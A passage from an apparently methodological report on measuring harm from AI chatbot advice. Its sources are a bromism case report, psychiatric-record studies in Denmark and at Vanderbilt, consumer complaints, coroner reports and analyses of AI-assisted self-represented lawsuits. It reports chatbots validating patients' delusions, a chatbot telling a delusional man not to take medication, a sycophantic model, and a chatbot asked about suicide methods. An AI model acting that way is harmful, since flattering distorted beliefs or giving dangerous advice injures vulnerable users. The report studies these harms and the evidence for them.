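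The evidence that bromide made the man ill is strong. Doctors have known about bromism for more than a century, and it may once have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. He got better over three weeks as the bromide left his body. He was also taking an antipsychotic drug, but he stayed well after his doctors withdrew it. The main doubt is whether something else caused his illness. He ate a very restricted diet and was short of several vitamins, including B12, and a severe lack of B12 can cause psychosis by itself. An assessor who dismissed that possibility would score the question about other causes +2 instead of −1, for a total of 8, and bromide would still be a "probable" cause. The rating would reach "definite" only if he took bromide again and fell ill again.

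The case against ChatGPT is much weaker. The question about timing also applies here, since advice cannot cause a decision that came before it. But the evidence for the timing is the memory of a man recovering from psychosis. He also seems to have decided to give up chloride before he asked ChatGPT what could replace it.

The questions about stopping and restarting don't apply to this case, because a drug acts only while it is in the body, but a single piece of advice can have its effect as soon as someone reads it. The man's recovery after he stopped taking bromide doesn't show why he started. Stopping and restarting would make more sense for someone whose delusions grew during months of conversation with a chatbot, because doctors could watch whether the delusions faded when the conversations stopped. Even then, the patient would probably be getting medication and sleep at the same time.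 Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists who report a case of psychosis in a chatbot user, write that it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or existing illness getting worse. The later discussion of Danish psychiatric notes returns to this problem.

The question about other causes still applies, but it is harder to answer for a decision than for a disease. Although a blood test can rule out many other explanations of a psychosis, no test can rule out that the man read about bromide on a website, remembered it from his nutrition course or saw it on an online seller's page. Other people have developed bromism in recent years from supplements, sedatives and cough medicine, with no chatbot involved.

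### What the missing transcript costs

A transcript would do for advice roughly what the blood test did for bromide. It would show what the man was exposed to, how much of it and when. Eichenberger and colleagues had no access to his conversation, and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. Depending on what it contained, the transcript could have pointed to quite different conclusions:

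| What the transcript might have shown | Effect on the points for advice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| He asked how to replace salt in his food, and ChatGPT introduced bromide and recommended eating it | Other causes +2, toxic amount +1, objective evidence +1, timing still +2 | 6 (probable) |
| He had already bought bromide when he first asked ChatGPT about it | Timing −1, other causes still −1 | −2 (doubtful) |

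In a third possible version, ChatGPT listed bromide as a substitute for chloride in cleaning products and the man misunderstood. Eichenberger and colleagues think the answer he read was likely about such other uses. The answer could still be a cause of his illness, because he might otherwise never have thought of bromide, but the main mistake would be his. ChatGPT's only failure might be that it didn't ask why he wanted to know. Proving that advice caused a bad outcome therefore doesn't prove that the advice was wrong, and a company trying to prevent similar cases would need to know whether it was.

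Without a transcript, the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about the purpose. This shows that the hazard existed, but it is weak evidence of what the man read, because a chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the question and the earlier conversation. Some of this uncertainty disappears as a story spreads. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists the case under a headline saying that ChatGPT reportedly suggested bromide as a chloride substitute, "Leading to Bromism and Hospitalization".

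The uncertainty in the two judgements also compounds. If an assessor is 95% sure that bromide caused the psychosis and 50% sure that ChatGPT's answer caused the man to take bromide, the chance that the answer caused the psychosis is 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%. In the WHO-UMC system, bromide's role would be at least "probable", while the advice's role would be "possible" or, because the transcript isn't available, "unassessable".

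The case report is still useful because it gives doctors a reason to ask confused patients what they have been eating and where they got the idea, and gives companies a question to test their chatbots on. But it would not exist without a strange blood test and a patient who recovered well enough to explain himself. If the man had followed a chatbot's advice to take too much of a common painkiller, his doctors could have treated the overdose without learning about the chatbot.

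### Lawsuits as evidence

A court can obtain evidence that a doctor cannot. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can order a company to hand over a user's conversations if it still has them. The court can also compel the user, relatives and company engineers to testify under oath, and opposing lawyers can challenge their testimony. If the man with bromism had sued OpenAI, his lawyers might have recovered the transcript that his doctors never saw.

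But most of this happens after the lawsuit begins. Newspapers usually report the complaint that opens a case, which contains only one side's allegations and may quote the worst few lines from thousands of messages. Many cases settle before trial, often on confidential terms, so the public may never see the rest of the conversation.

The plaintiff in these cases must usually show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. Some American courts have connected this standard to relative risk. If an exposure multiplies a risk by R and never prevents the outcome, it caused (R − 1) ÷ R of the bad outcomes among exposed people. That share is 50% when R is 2, so if the relative risk is above 2, the exposure more likely than not caused any given case, provided nothing else distinguishes the case.

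With the CMA's ratio of five, the formula gives 80%. In the invented example with sick and healthy people, the ratio was even higher and the true share was zero, so a lawyer who used the formula to argue that AI advice probably caused a client's injury could be wrong. The formula can also mislead in a company's favour. In the earlier example with 10,000 users, the relative risk was 140 ÷ 160, or about 0.9, yet the chatbot had caused 40 of the 140 bad outcomes. For an individual case, the transcript and the medical records are better evidence than the average.

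Lawsuits also give a distorted picture of which harms are common. Lawyers who are paid a share of the winnings look for severe injuries, clear evidence and defendants with money. A family whose son died has a much better chance of finding a lawyer than an investor who lost £100 to an overpriced fund, even if there are a million such investors. People who never realise that advice hurt them do not sue. The plaintiff may also be someone other than the chatbot's user, as in the Dela Torre case, where the insurer is suing OpenAI over advice that Dela Torre allegedly received.

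State governments select cases differently. Pennsylvania, for example, sued Character.AI after one of its characters claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. A state can often win a case over unlicensed practice or misleading claims without proving that the product injured any particular person, so a victory might not show whether the AI's advice caused harm. The evidence could be more useful than the verdict, because a state may be able to demand a company's internal records about many users, including how often the company detected dangerous conversations and how it responded. The number of lawsuits doesn't reliably indicate the number of victims, since several states may rely on the same few incidents, and an attorney general may join a case because other states have already done much of the work.

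## What medical notes and complaint files can reveal

Lawsuits bring out only the cases that somebody chose to pursue. Researchers can instead pick a group of people in advance and look for cases among all of them, whether or not anyone complained. Drug safety specialists call this active surveillance. The cheapest way to do it for AI advice is to search notes that doctors and nurses have already written:

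1. Choose a population, such as everyone a psychiatric service treated over three years.
2. Search their notes for words such as "ChatGPT" and "chatbot", including misspellings.
3. Have people read each match and discard the irrelevant ones, such as a note that a patient works for an AI company.
4. Sort the remaining patients by the part the chatbot seems to have played, with a rule for settling disagreements between readers.

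The two main studies of this kind come from psychiatry. Psychiatric notes suit the method because they often record what patients believe and how they spend their time, which a surgeon's notes rarely do.

### The Danish notes

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, searched the psychiatric service records of a Danish region of about 1.4 million people. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients and more than ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025, according to Petrova (2026) in *AI and mental health*. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings generated by ChatGPT, such as "ChatJPT".

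The researchers found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of them read the notes and agreed that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 of the patients. Eleven of the 38 had worsening delusions (fixed false beliefs). In six cases the chatbot seemed to worsen suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about self-harm. Five patients with eating disorders had used it to fixate on calories. Others had worse mania, or used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

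The researchers also recorded helpful uses. Thirty-two patients had used a chatbot to understand their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company, and another 20 had used one to organise practical tasks. At least 36 of the 126 patients fell into none of these groups.

Some of these harms did not require wrong advice. A chatbot could give a patient with anorexia the correct number of calories in an apple fifty times a day, and a test of its answers would find no errors.

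### Why the 38 patients do not give a risk

Neither 0.07% (38 divided by 54,000) nor 30% (38 divided by 126) measures the risk of chatbots harming patients or users.

The 0.07% figure is a share of all 54,000 patients, including those who never used a chatbot, and it misses any harm that wasn't recorded in the notes. Nobody knows how many of the patients were users. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a Dutch survey of 771 adults with a past or present mental health condition, 38% of whom had used generative AI to talk about psychological complaints. If the same share of the Danish patients had done so, there would be about 20,500 users, and the notes would mention chatbot use by fewer than 1 in 160 of them. The 20,500 estimate is probably too high, since the records begin before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But even with a tenth as many users,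 the notes would have missed about 94% of them.

The 30% figure has the opposite problem, because doctors are more likely to write about a chatbot that told a patient to stop taking medicine than one that suggested a soup recipe. The same notes could come from very different risks, as in this invented example with 10,000 users:

| | Chatbots harm 1% of users | Chatbots harm 20% of users |
|---|---|---|
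| Harmed users | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmed users in the notes | 38 (38% of them) | 38 (1.9% of them) |
| Other users in the notes | 88 (0.9% of them) | 88 (1.1% of them) |
| Harmed share of users in the notes | 30% | 30% |

The first column seems closer to how doctors write notes, so 30% is probably much too high. If chatbots did cause most of the 38 cases, 0.07% probably understates the risk to users. That leaves a range whose top is more than 400 times its bottom. The estimate also depends on attributing the cases to chatbots, and the researchers acknowledge that the patients might have got worse anyway.

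In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says the study found only "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that there were many more harmful cases, but the notes also missed harmless and helpful uses, and probably a larger share of them. For the same reason, comparing the 38 patients with the 52 who used chatbots constructively or for practical tasks can't show net harm. Østergaard also says we now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia. This is reasonable as advice to be careful, since a psychiatrist loses little by raising the subject, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

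### Delusions with and without a chatbot

A study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee looked specifically at psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, often through delusions or hallucinations. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and discarded incidental matches, which left 73 people in three groups:

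| Group | What the notes described | Patients | In their first psychotic episode | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | Chatbot use that made psychosis worse | 28 | 17 (61%) | 27.5 |
| AI-related psychotic content | Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) | 36.5 |
| Neutral | Ordinary use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) | 29 |

"AI psychosis" is a label for these cases, not an established diagnosis. People with psychosis had delusions about radios and televisions long before chatbots existed, so a delusion about AI does not by itself mean that a chatbot contributed to it. Somebody has to read the notes to identify the second group, because a program that counted every delusion involving AI would have found twice as many cases. However, some people in this group may have used a chatbot without anyone recording it.

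The researchers then sorted the 28 patients with AI psychosis into four categories that they had chosen beforehand:

- Amplifier (18 patients): the chatbot worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas.
- Object (6 patients): the AI itself became the focus of the delusion.
- Catalyst (3 patients): chatbot use set off new symptoms in someone who had been healthy.
- Coauthor (no patients): the person and the chatbot developed a harmful story together over many exchanges.

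One patient fitted none of the categories. The two raters agreed 83% of the time, and a third person settled the rest. Assigning the labels at random in the same proportions would have produced about 47% agreement, so the ratings are fairly consistent but far from exact. No patient fell into the coauthor category, but that may only be because doctors rarely see the conversations, and coauthorship would be hard to recognise without a transcript.

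These results bear on the question that Pierre and colleagues left open, whether such cases are new illness or existing illness getting worse. They suggest that chatbots more often worsen psychosis than start it. The raters called the chatbot a catalyst in only three of the 28 cases, although 17 of the patients were in their first psychotic episode. A first episode can still involve existing illness, because symptoms often build up before a person first sees a psychiatrist. Twenty-four of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient psychiatric treatment, including at least 13 of the 17 in a first episode.

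Judging whether a chatbot contributed to an illness depends on knowing which came first, because heavy chatbot use can be an early symptom. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) describes a woman who became delusional about her dead brother after several sleepless days and heavy chatbot use. Using the chatbot may have kept her awake, or she may have turned to it because she was already becoming ill and could not sleep. A doctor who first sees such a patient after the delusions begin has to rely on what she and her family remember.

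### Why first episodes stand out

Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). This is plausible, since someone who has had schizophrenia for twenty years already has an explanation for hearing voices.

But the finding could also come from how doctors take notes. They tend to ask more questions when a patient first becomes psychotic, because they don't yet know why. If thorough questioning were the whole explanation, it should also have turned up a lot of neutral chatbot use in first episodes, but only three of the 17 neutral users were having one. However, doctors looking for a cause may write down chatbot use only when it seems a possible cause. Age is a weaker explanation, because the neutral users were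 about as young as the patients with AI psychosis.

The timing of the cases is also hard to interpret. Twenty-four of the 28 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the search period, about 16 would have appeared after that date. The excess is consistent with GPT-4o being worse than earlier models, but growing chatbot use and doctors' greater awareness of AI psychosis could also explain it. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

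They estimate the prevalence of AI psychosis at 0.013%, or 28 of 215,712 mental health patients. This estimate has the same faults as the Danish 0.07%. It also counts all mental health patients in the denominator, although only those with a psychosis diagnosis could count as cases. If 1 in 20 patients had such a diagnosis, the share among them would be about 0.26%, or 20 times higher. The hospital may not be typical either, since its clinicians searched the records after noticing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions.

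The Vanderbilt researchers say their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's figures, which show possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The resemblance is probably a coincidence. OpenAI counted signs of illness in a single week, whether or not ChatGPT had contributed to the illness, while the researchers counted patients over more than three years whose worsening was blamed on a chatbot in their notes. Among 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 560,000 people, many of whom would have been ill without ChatGPT.

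### How cases go missing

A harmful conversation reaches a researcher only if several people pass it on, starting with the patient, who may not mention it. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. The share who had told a physician must be lower still. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of chatbot use by psychiatric patients, points out that some patients admit to using a chatbot but withhold what they told it.

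Doctors could ask patients whether they had used a chatbot, but the Danish service did not do so routinely. A doctor who does hear about a chatbot may not write it down, and a search for "ChatGPT" will miss a note that mentions only "Gemini" or "an app on her phone". Suppose that chatbots harm 1,000 patients, 16% of them tell their doctor they used one, half of those doctors make a note and the search finds three quarters of the notes. The study would then find 60 of the 1,000 cases.

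Researchers have to search the notes for words because medical records have no standard code for chatbot use. Hospitals code diagnoses, so a researcher can count patients with schizophrenia without reading any notes. If a code for chatbot advice existed and doctors used it, researchers could count cases across a whole country. They would still need to read the notes to judge whether the advice did harm.

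Recorded cases can also rise because doctors become more aware of the problem, even if the amount of harm stays the same. Suppose chatbots harm 100 patients every year, and doctors record 5% of the cases in the first year and 20% in the third. The number of recorded cases would rise from 5 to 20. The Danish notes showed a clear increase over time, and Østergaard thinks greater staff awareness probably explains part of it.

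### Asking every patient

The obvious remedy is to ask everyone about chatbots when they first come for care, as doctors already ask about alcohol and medicines. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, offer psychiatrists a guide with five topics:

- AI use: which systems the patient uses and how much.
- Why: what the patient wants from them.
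- Attachment: what the relationship with the AI means to the patient emotionally.
- Reality and risk: whether the conversations affect the patient's beliefs, treatment decisions or safety.
- Effect on functioning: what they do to daily life, relationships and recovery.

This should help a psychiatrist understand a patient, but it is not designed for counting. Hudon and colleagues based the topics on their reading of the literature and have not validated them. They say AWARE is not a screening tool and that clinicians should pursue the subject only as far as it is relevant to the patient. If doctors ask only when a chatbot seems relevant, the records will still omit harmless use, and researchers will still lack a denominator.

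A few fixed, tick-box questions would work better for measurement. A clinic could ask every new patient whether they had consulted a chatbot about their health in the past month, and whether they had started, stopped or put off any treatment because of it. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 new patients say they have consulted one, and 150 of those stopped a medicine as a result. The clinic would know that 5% of users had stopped a medicine because of a chatbot, and could follow up those 150 patients and similar patients who hadn't stopped one. It could also ask them for permission to save the conversation, which would supply the kind of transcript missing in the bromide case.

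Some patients would still deny using a chatbot, and a question that links chatbots with treatment might encourage others to blame a chatbot. Recorded cases would also jump in the year a clinic began asking, so only trends after that point would be meaningful. Even so, a routine question would fix the worst fault of the Danish and Vanderbilt figures with fairly little effort.

### Poisonings, emergencies and deaths

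Poison centres seem like a promising place to look for harm from bad advice about medicines and chemicals. In the United States, 55 centres send their cases to a national database in near real time. *Trends in US Pediatric Unintentional Nonprescription Cold and Cough, Analgesic and Antipyretic* explains that each case gets codes for the product and for the reason for the exposure, such as intentional abuse. The codes do not record where the person got the idea. The man who ate bromide would be recorded as a bromide case, indistinguishable from someone who took it in an old sedative. There seems to be no published count of AI-related calls to poison centres. Staff already speak to callers, so they could make such a count possible by asking where the advice came from.

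Researchers could search emergency department notes as they could psychiatric notes, although emergency doctors have less time to ask how a patient reached a decision. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. The paper recommends asking patients which models they use, how often and for what. A search of emergency notes would miss people who delayed seeking care and died at home.

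Coroners investigate some of those deaths. In England and Wales, a coroner who sees a risk of future deaths must report it to whoever could reduce it, and these reports are public. Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025) found 40 that raised concerns about a particular poison, suicide forums or both, so counting them by theme is feasible. There seems to be no comparable count for chatbots. Patient Safety Learning's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for ‘most successful’ way* describes one case, reporting evidence from a March 2026 inquest that a 16-year-old boy had asked ChatGPT about suicide methods hours before he died. A count would give a minimum, since coroners write these reports only when they think somebody could prevent further deaths.

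Coroners also have trouble obtaining conversations. *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025) is a report to Google on the death of a boy who had visited a harmful website. According to the copy on InquestIQ, police could examine the boy's online activity only because his parents supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords. An inquest could easily miss a chatbot conversation if nobody knew the password.

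### Complaints about chatbots and money

Consumer agencies hold complaints from people who never saw a doctor. For *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, Gizmodo obtained the 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had received over about a year, up to the summer of 2025. Many had nothing to do with advice. Some people could not cancel a subscription or had paid a fake ChatGPT site. But one person reported burned skin after following instructions for cleaning a washing machine, and another reported a sick dog after asking how to feed a puppy. A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication.

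FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* later found about 200 complaints against AI companies in the agency's database. The two sets probably overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. News articles also repeat cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found that 71 articles described 36 separate cases.

Neither news outlet could verify the complaints. Some seem to come from people who were still unwell when they wrote, and a chatbot may have drafted at least one, which is presented as testimony "from within the system itself". Tens of millions of people in the US use ChatGPT, so the small number of complaints reflects how rarely people think of writing to the FTC more than it reflects the rate of harm. The complaints are more useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for, such as bad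 advice about cleaning a washing machine.

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial businesses, has a much larger file. It resolved more than 220,000 cases in the year to March 2026 (Financial Ombudsman Service, *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*). But it said in its response to the Mills Review that financial "advice" from an AI platform falls outside its remit (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). Someone who loses money on a chatbot's pension advice therefore can't get a ruling, and the loss won't appear among the resolved cases, however common such losses become.

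In a small sample, the ombudsman estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. Some replies were clearer as a result, which may particularly help people who struggle to write. Others cited laws or earlier decisions that did not exist, and staff had to spend time checking them. In some types of case, heavy AI use was also associated with more entrenched positions and more requests for a final decision. These findings are evidence of delay and extra work, but the ombudsman has not reported whether AI users win less often.

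Some of the missing financial cases may be at Citizens Advice, a British charity that helps people with debts and other problems. Harris (2026) writes in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that consumer groups such as Citizens Advice are receiving more complaints from people who sought financial advice from AI, but he gives no number. The ombudsman could start its own count by logging every enquiry about AI advice that it has to turn away, including how the person acted on the advice and how much they lost.

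## What court records show about people who sue with AI help

Courts keep much fuller records than psychiatric services or consumer agencies do. A US federal court opens a file for each lawsuit, lists every document the judge or either side adds, and records how the case ended and whether each side had a lawyer. Researchers who study people without lawyers, known as pro se litigants, therefore have a complete count of cases for calculating rates, which the Danish and Vanderbilt researchers lacked.

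Courts do not routinely record who used a chatbot, so researchers have to infer chatbot use from the timing of lawsuits and the writing style of the filings. Court records also leave out disputes that end before anyone sues, and people who decided not to sue because of a chatbot's advice.

### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding those filed by prisoners. Pro se (self-represented) cases made up about 11% of the total through fiscal 2022 and 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. The number of pro se cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025.

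Several details fit the idea that AI contributed. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, the people who choose to sue. It was concentrated in types of cases where people already often represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and was almost absent from patent and insurance cases. All but six states had more pro se cases in 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT. The number of cases with lawyers stayed about the same, which suggests that most of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued. But that number would also have stayed the same if some people had dropped their lawyers while others hired one for the first time.

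Shah and Levy could see how AI led people to sue in Vermont. Immigrants who have waited too long for a decision on an application can ask a federal court to order one. Members of online forums shared instructions for using AI to do this in Vermont, and pro se cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. One person described using Microsoft Copilot to draft the request and then paying a lawyer found online $150 to check it. Shah and Levy regard the individual cases as legitimate.

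The courts also have more to do in each case. A docket entry is an item on the court's list for a case, such as a motion, a reply or an order. Before ChatGPT, pro se cases averaged 16.9 entries in their first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, they averaged 23.3, an increase of 38%. Total entries per court from these cases rose by 158%, mostly because there were more cases. Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

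### Testing for a change at ChatGPT's release

An interrupted time series is a way of testing whether a trend changed at a known date. Cohen-Sasson, in *The New Pro Se* (2026), applied it to about 2.8 million federal filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025, with ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as the date. The usual equation is:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃X(T − T₀) + ε

Y is the percentage of cases in a quarter with a pro se plaintiff, T is the number of the quarter, and T₀ is the quarter of the release. X is 0 before the release and 1 after it, so the terms containing X apply only afterwards. ε is the random variation that the rest of the equation leaves unexplained. The four coefficients describe two straight lines:

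- β₀ is the level at the start.
- β₁ is the slope before the release, in percentage points per quarter.
- β₂ is the change in level, meaning an immediate jump at the release.
- β₃ is the change in slope, meaning how much faster the percentage rises each quarter than it did before.

Cohen-Sasson estimated a jump of 1.09 points, with a p-value of 0.171. Chance alone would produce a jump at least that large about 17% of the time. The slope rose by 0.73 points a quarter, a change that chance would produce less than 0.1% of the time. According to the equation, the percentage ten quarters after the release is about 1.09 + 10 × 0.73 = 8.4 points higher than it would have been under the old trend.

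We would expect a steeper slope without a jump if people took up chatbots gradually and the chatbots improved, but we would expect the same from anything else that built up between 2023 and 2025. A jump in the month of ChatGPT's release would have been more convincing, because few other causes would have had the same timing. Some of the rise also came too early for ChatGPT to explain. The average over the whole period before the release was 11.3%, but the last four quarters of that period were already at 13.1%.

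Neither study claims to prove that AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy write only that the figures are hard to explain unless AI played some part.

### Debt and weaker federal enforcement

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) offers two other explanations. The first is debt. US household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more people were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. According to the critique, people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers.

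This would explain a rise in pro se defendants, but their number fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896 in fiscal 2025. Hardship could still have led more people to sue without a lawyer, for example to stop a foreclosure. If so, a larger share of them would probably have asked the court to waive its filing fee, but Cohen-Sasson found that the share of pro se cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

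The Great Recession of the late 2000s gives a rough idea of how much economic hardship can increase pro se filings. Georgetown Law puts the rise between 2008 and 2012 at 42%, while Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* gives a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Both are well below the 79% by which filings in fiscal 2025 exceeded the average before ChatGPT, so debt may explain some of the recent increase, but probably not most of it.

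The second explanation is weaker federal enforcement. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new lawsuits. People who might once have relied on these agencies may have gone to court themselves.

The change in federal enforcement can't explain the increases in 2023 and 2024, but it is a serious alternative explanation for 2025, when more than half of the total increase occurred. It would also produce more civil rights and consumer cases, so the concentration in those categories doesn't favour AI over enforcement as the cause. But Cohen-Sasson found that the pro se share also rose by 5.2 percentage points in injury claims and 3.3 points in contract disputes. Federal enforcement matters much less in those cases, so these increases better support the AI explanation.

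### Detecting AI text

Shah and Levy also looked for AI-written text in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. They ran a random sample of 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, 1,600 in all, through a commercial detector called Pangram. Pangram detected AI text in one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. It then detected AI text in two of the 200 complaints from 2023, seven of those from 2024, 21 of those from 2025 and 36 (18%) of those from the first part of 2026. Because the sample had only 200 complaints a year, the 2026 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

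Georgetown Law objects that such detectors often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. It adds that the study supporting Pangram's accuracy did not include legal documents. But the detector made at most one mistake on the 800 older complaints, which are legal documents. If it missed paraphrased AI text, the true share in 2026 would be higher than 18%.

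The point about non-native speakers is harder to dismiss. The complaints came from a public archive that depends mostly on uploads by lawyers, journalists and researchers, so it underrepresents pro se complaints. A detector could do well on lawyers' writing and still make many mistakes with immigrants who write their own complaints.

The sample of 1,600 complaints includes some by lawyers, although Georgetown Law describes them all as the work of pro se litigants. It probably leans towards lawyers' complaints, so 18% is not the share of pro se litigants who use AI, which could well be higher. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a Stanford study of state courts, which handle nearly all US cases. More than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI. The Stanford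 researchers agree that ordinary detectors struggle with legal language, and they calibrated theirs for it.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would measure exposure to AI advice imperfectly. It would miss a woman who asked a chatbot whether to sue and then filled in the court's form in her own words, and it would count a man who had already decided to sue and used one only to correct his grammar.

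### Cases that have not finished

Comparing the outcomes of old and new lawsuits is hard because many of the new ones are unfinished. Suppose that judges dismiss half of all cases after four months, the other half settle after 15 months, and the records end in December 2025. All the cases from 2023 will have finished, half of them by dismissal. Of the cases from early 2025, only the dismissed ones will have finished. A researcher who looked only at finished cases would conclude that the dismissal rate had doubled from 50% to 100%, when it was still 50%.

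Shah and Levy correct for this by giving every case the same amount of time. They choose a window W, usually 180 days, and keep only cases filed at least W days before the records end. They then calculate:

share finished within W days = kept cases that finished within W days ÷ all kept cases

They also compare outcomes only among cases that finished within the window. In the example, half of the cases in both years finish within 180 days, and all of those are dismissals, so the researcher correctly sees no change. This method leaves out cases that take longer. A longer window would include more of them but exclude the newest cases, which are the most likely to involve AI.

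With this correction, pro se cases finished about as quickly after ChatGPT as they had in 2015–2019, and their outcomes changed only a little:

| Outcome of pro se cases that finished within 180 days | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
| Settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Pro se side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Pro se side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Georgetown Law notes that losses fell by 6 percentage points and settlements rose by 3, and suggests that people who represent themselves may be doing better. It leaves out the 3-point rise in dismissals, which are usually defeats for a plaintiff. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%.

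Part of this improvement may come from the changing mix of pro se litigants. The table appears to include pro se defendants, whose share of pro se cases fell from about 19% to 9%. A dismissal favors the defendant, so defendants' defeats mostly appear as losses rather than dismissals. A smaller share of defendants would therefore reduce the share of losses even if nobody did any better. The safest reading is that results stayed about the same while the number of cases nearly doubled.

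### Complaints that look as if AI wrote them

Cohen-Sasson compared pro se complaints with each other, using a simpler and more transparent test than Pangram. It scores each complaint on three features that are common in AI writing:

- sentences of similar length
- words that AI systems overuse
- a varied vocabulary

A complaint is flagged if its average rank on the three measures is roughly in the top quarter. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also pass this threshold, so a flag does not prove AI use. Among complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

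The comparison covers civil rights cases and a mixed group of claims under other federal statutes, all filed after ChatGPT's release and already finished:

| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% (3 of 47) | 8.4% (28 of 333) |

The difference in wins is too small to mean anything with so few cases. The gap in dismissals is statistically significant, but Cohen-Sasson did not correct for unfinished cases in the way that Shah and Levy did, and acknowledges the problem. It could matter a lot here because flagged complaints became more common over time, so they are newer on average. Return to the invented example, in which every case has the same 50% chance of dismissal:

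| | Filed in 2023 | Filed in early 2025 | Finished | Dismissed | Apparent dismissal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 300 + 350 = 650 | 150 + 350 = 500 | 77% |
| Not flagged | 600 | 400 | 600 + 200 = 800 | 300 + 200 = 500 | 63% |

In this example, the flagged cases seem to do 14 points worse only because fewer of the slow ones have finished. Real cases don't divide so neatly, but an effect about half as large would explain the whole 7.5-point gap. Comparing flagged and unflagged cases from the same quarter over the same 180 days would show whether it does.

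The gap could be real even though the totals are nearly stable. If 18% of pro se cases had a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate would rise by only about 1.4 points (0.18 × 7.5).

### Whether a dismissal is harm

Even a real gap would not by itself be evidence of harm, since AI could raise the dismissal rate either by attracting weaker cases or by spoiling cases that people would have filed anyway. These invented figures show how different the two are:

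| | Plaintiffs | Dismissed | Not dismissed | Dismissal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 540 | 460 | 54% |
| AI attracts 500 weaker cases | 1,500 | 915 | 585 | 61% |
| AI spoils existing cases | 1,000 | 610 | 390 | 61% |

The dismissal rate is 61% whether AI attracts weaker cases or spoils existing ones. If it attracts weaker cases, 375 extra people go to court and fail, losing time and perhaps the $405 filing fee. Another 125 get further than they would have without AI, and some of them will receive money. If AI spoils existing cases, 70 people lose claims that they would have kept alive, and nobody gains.

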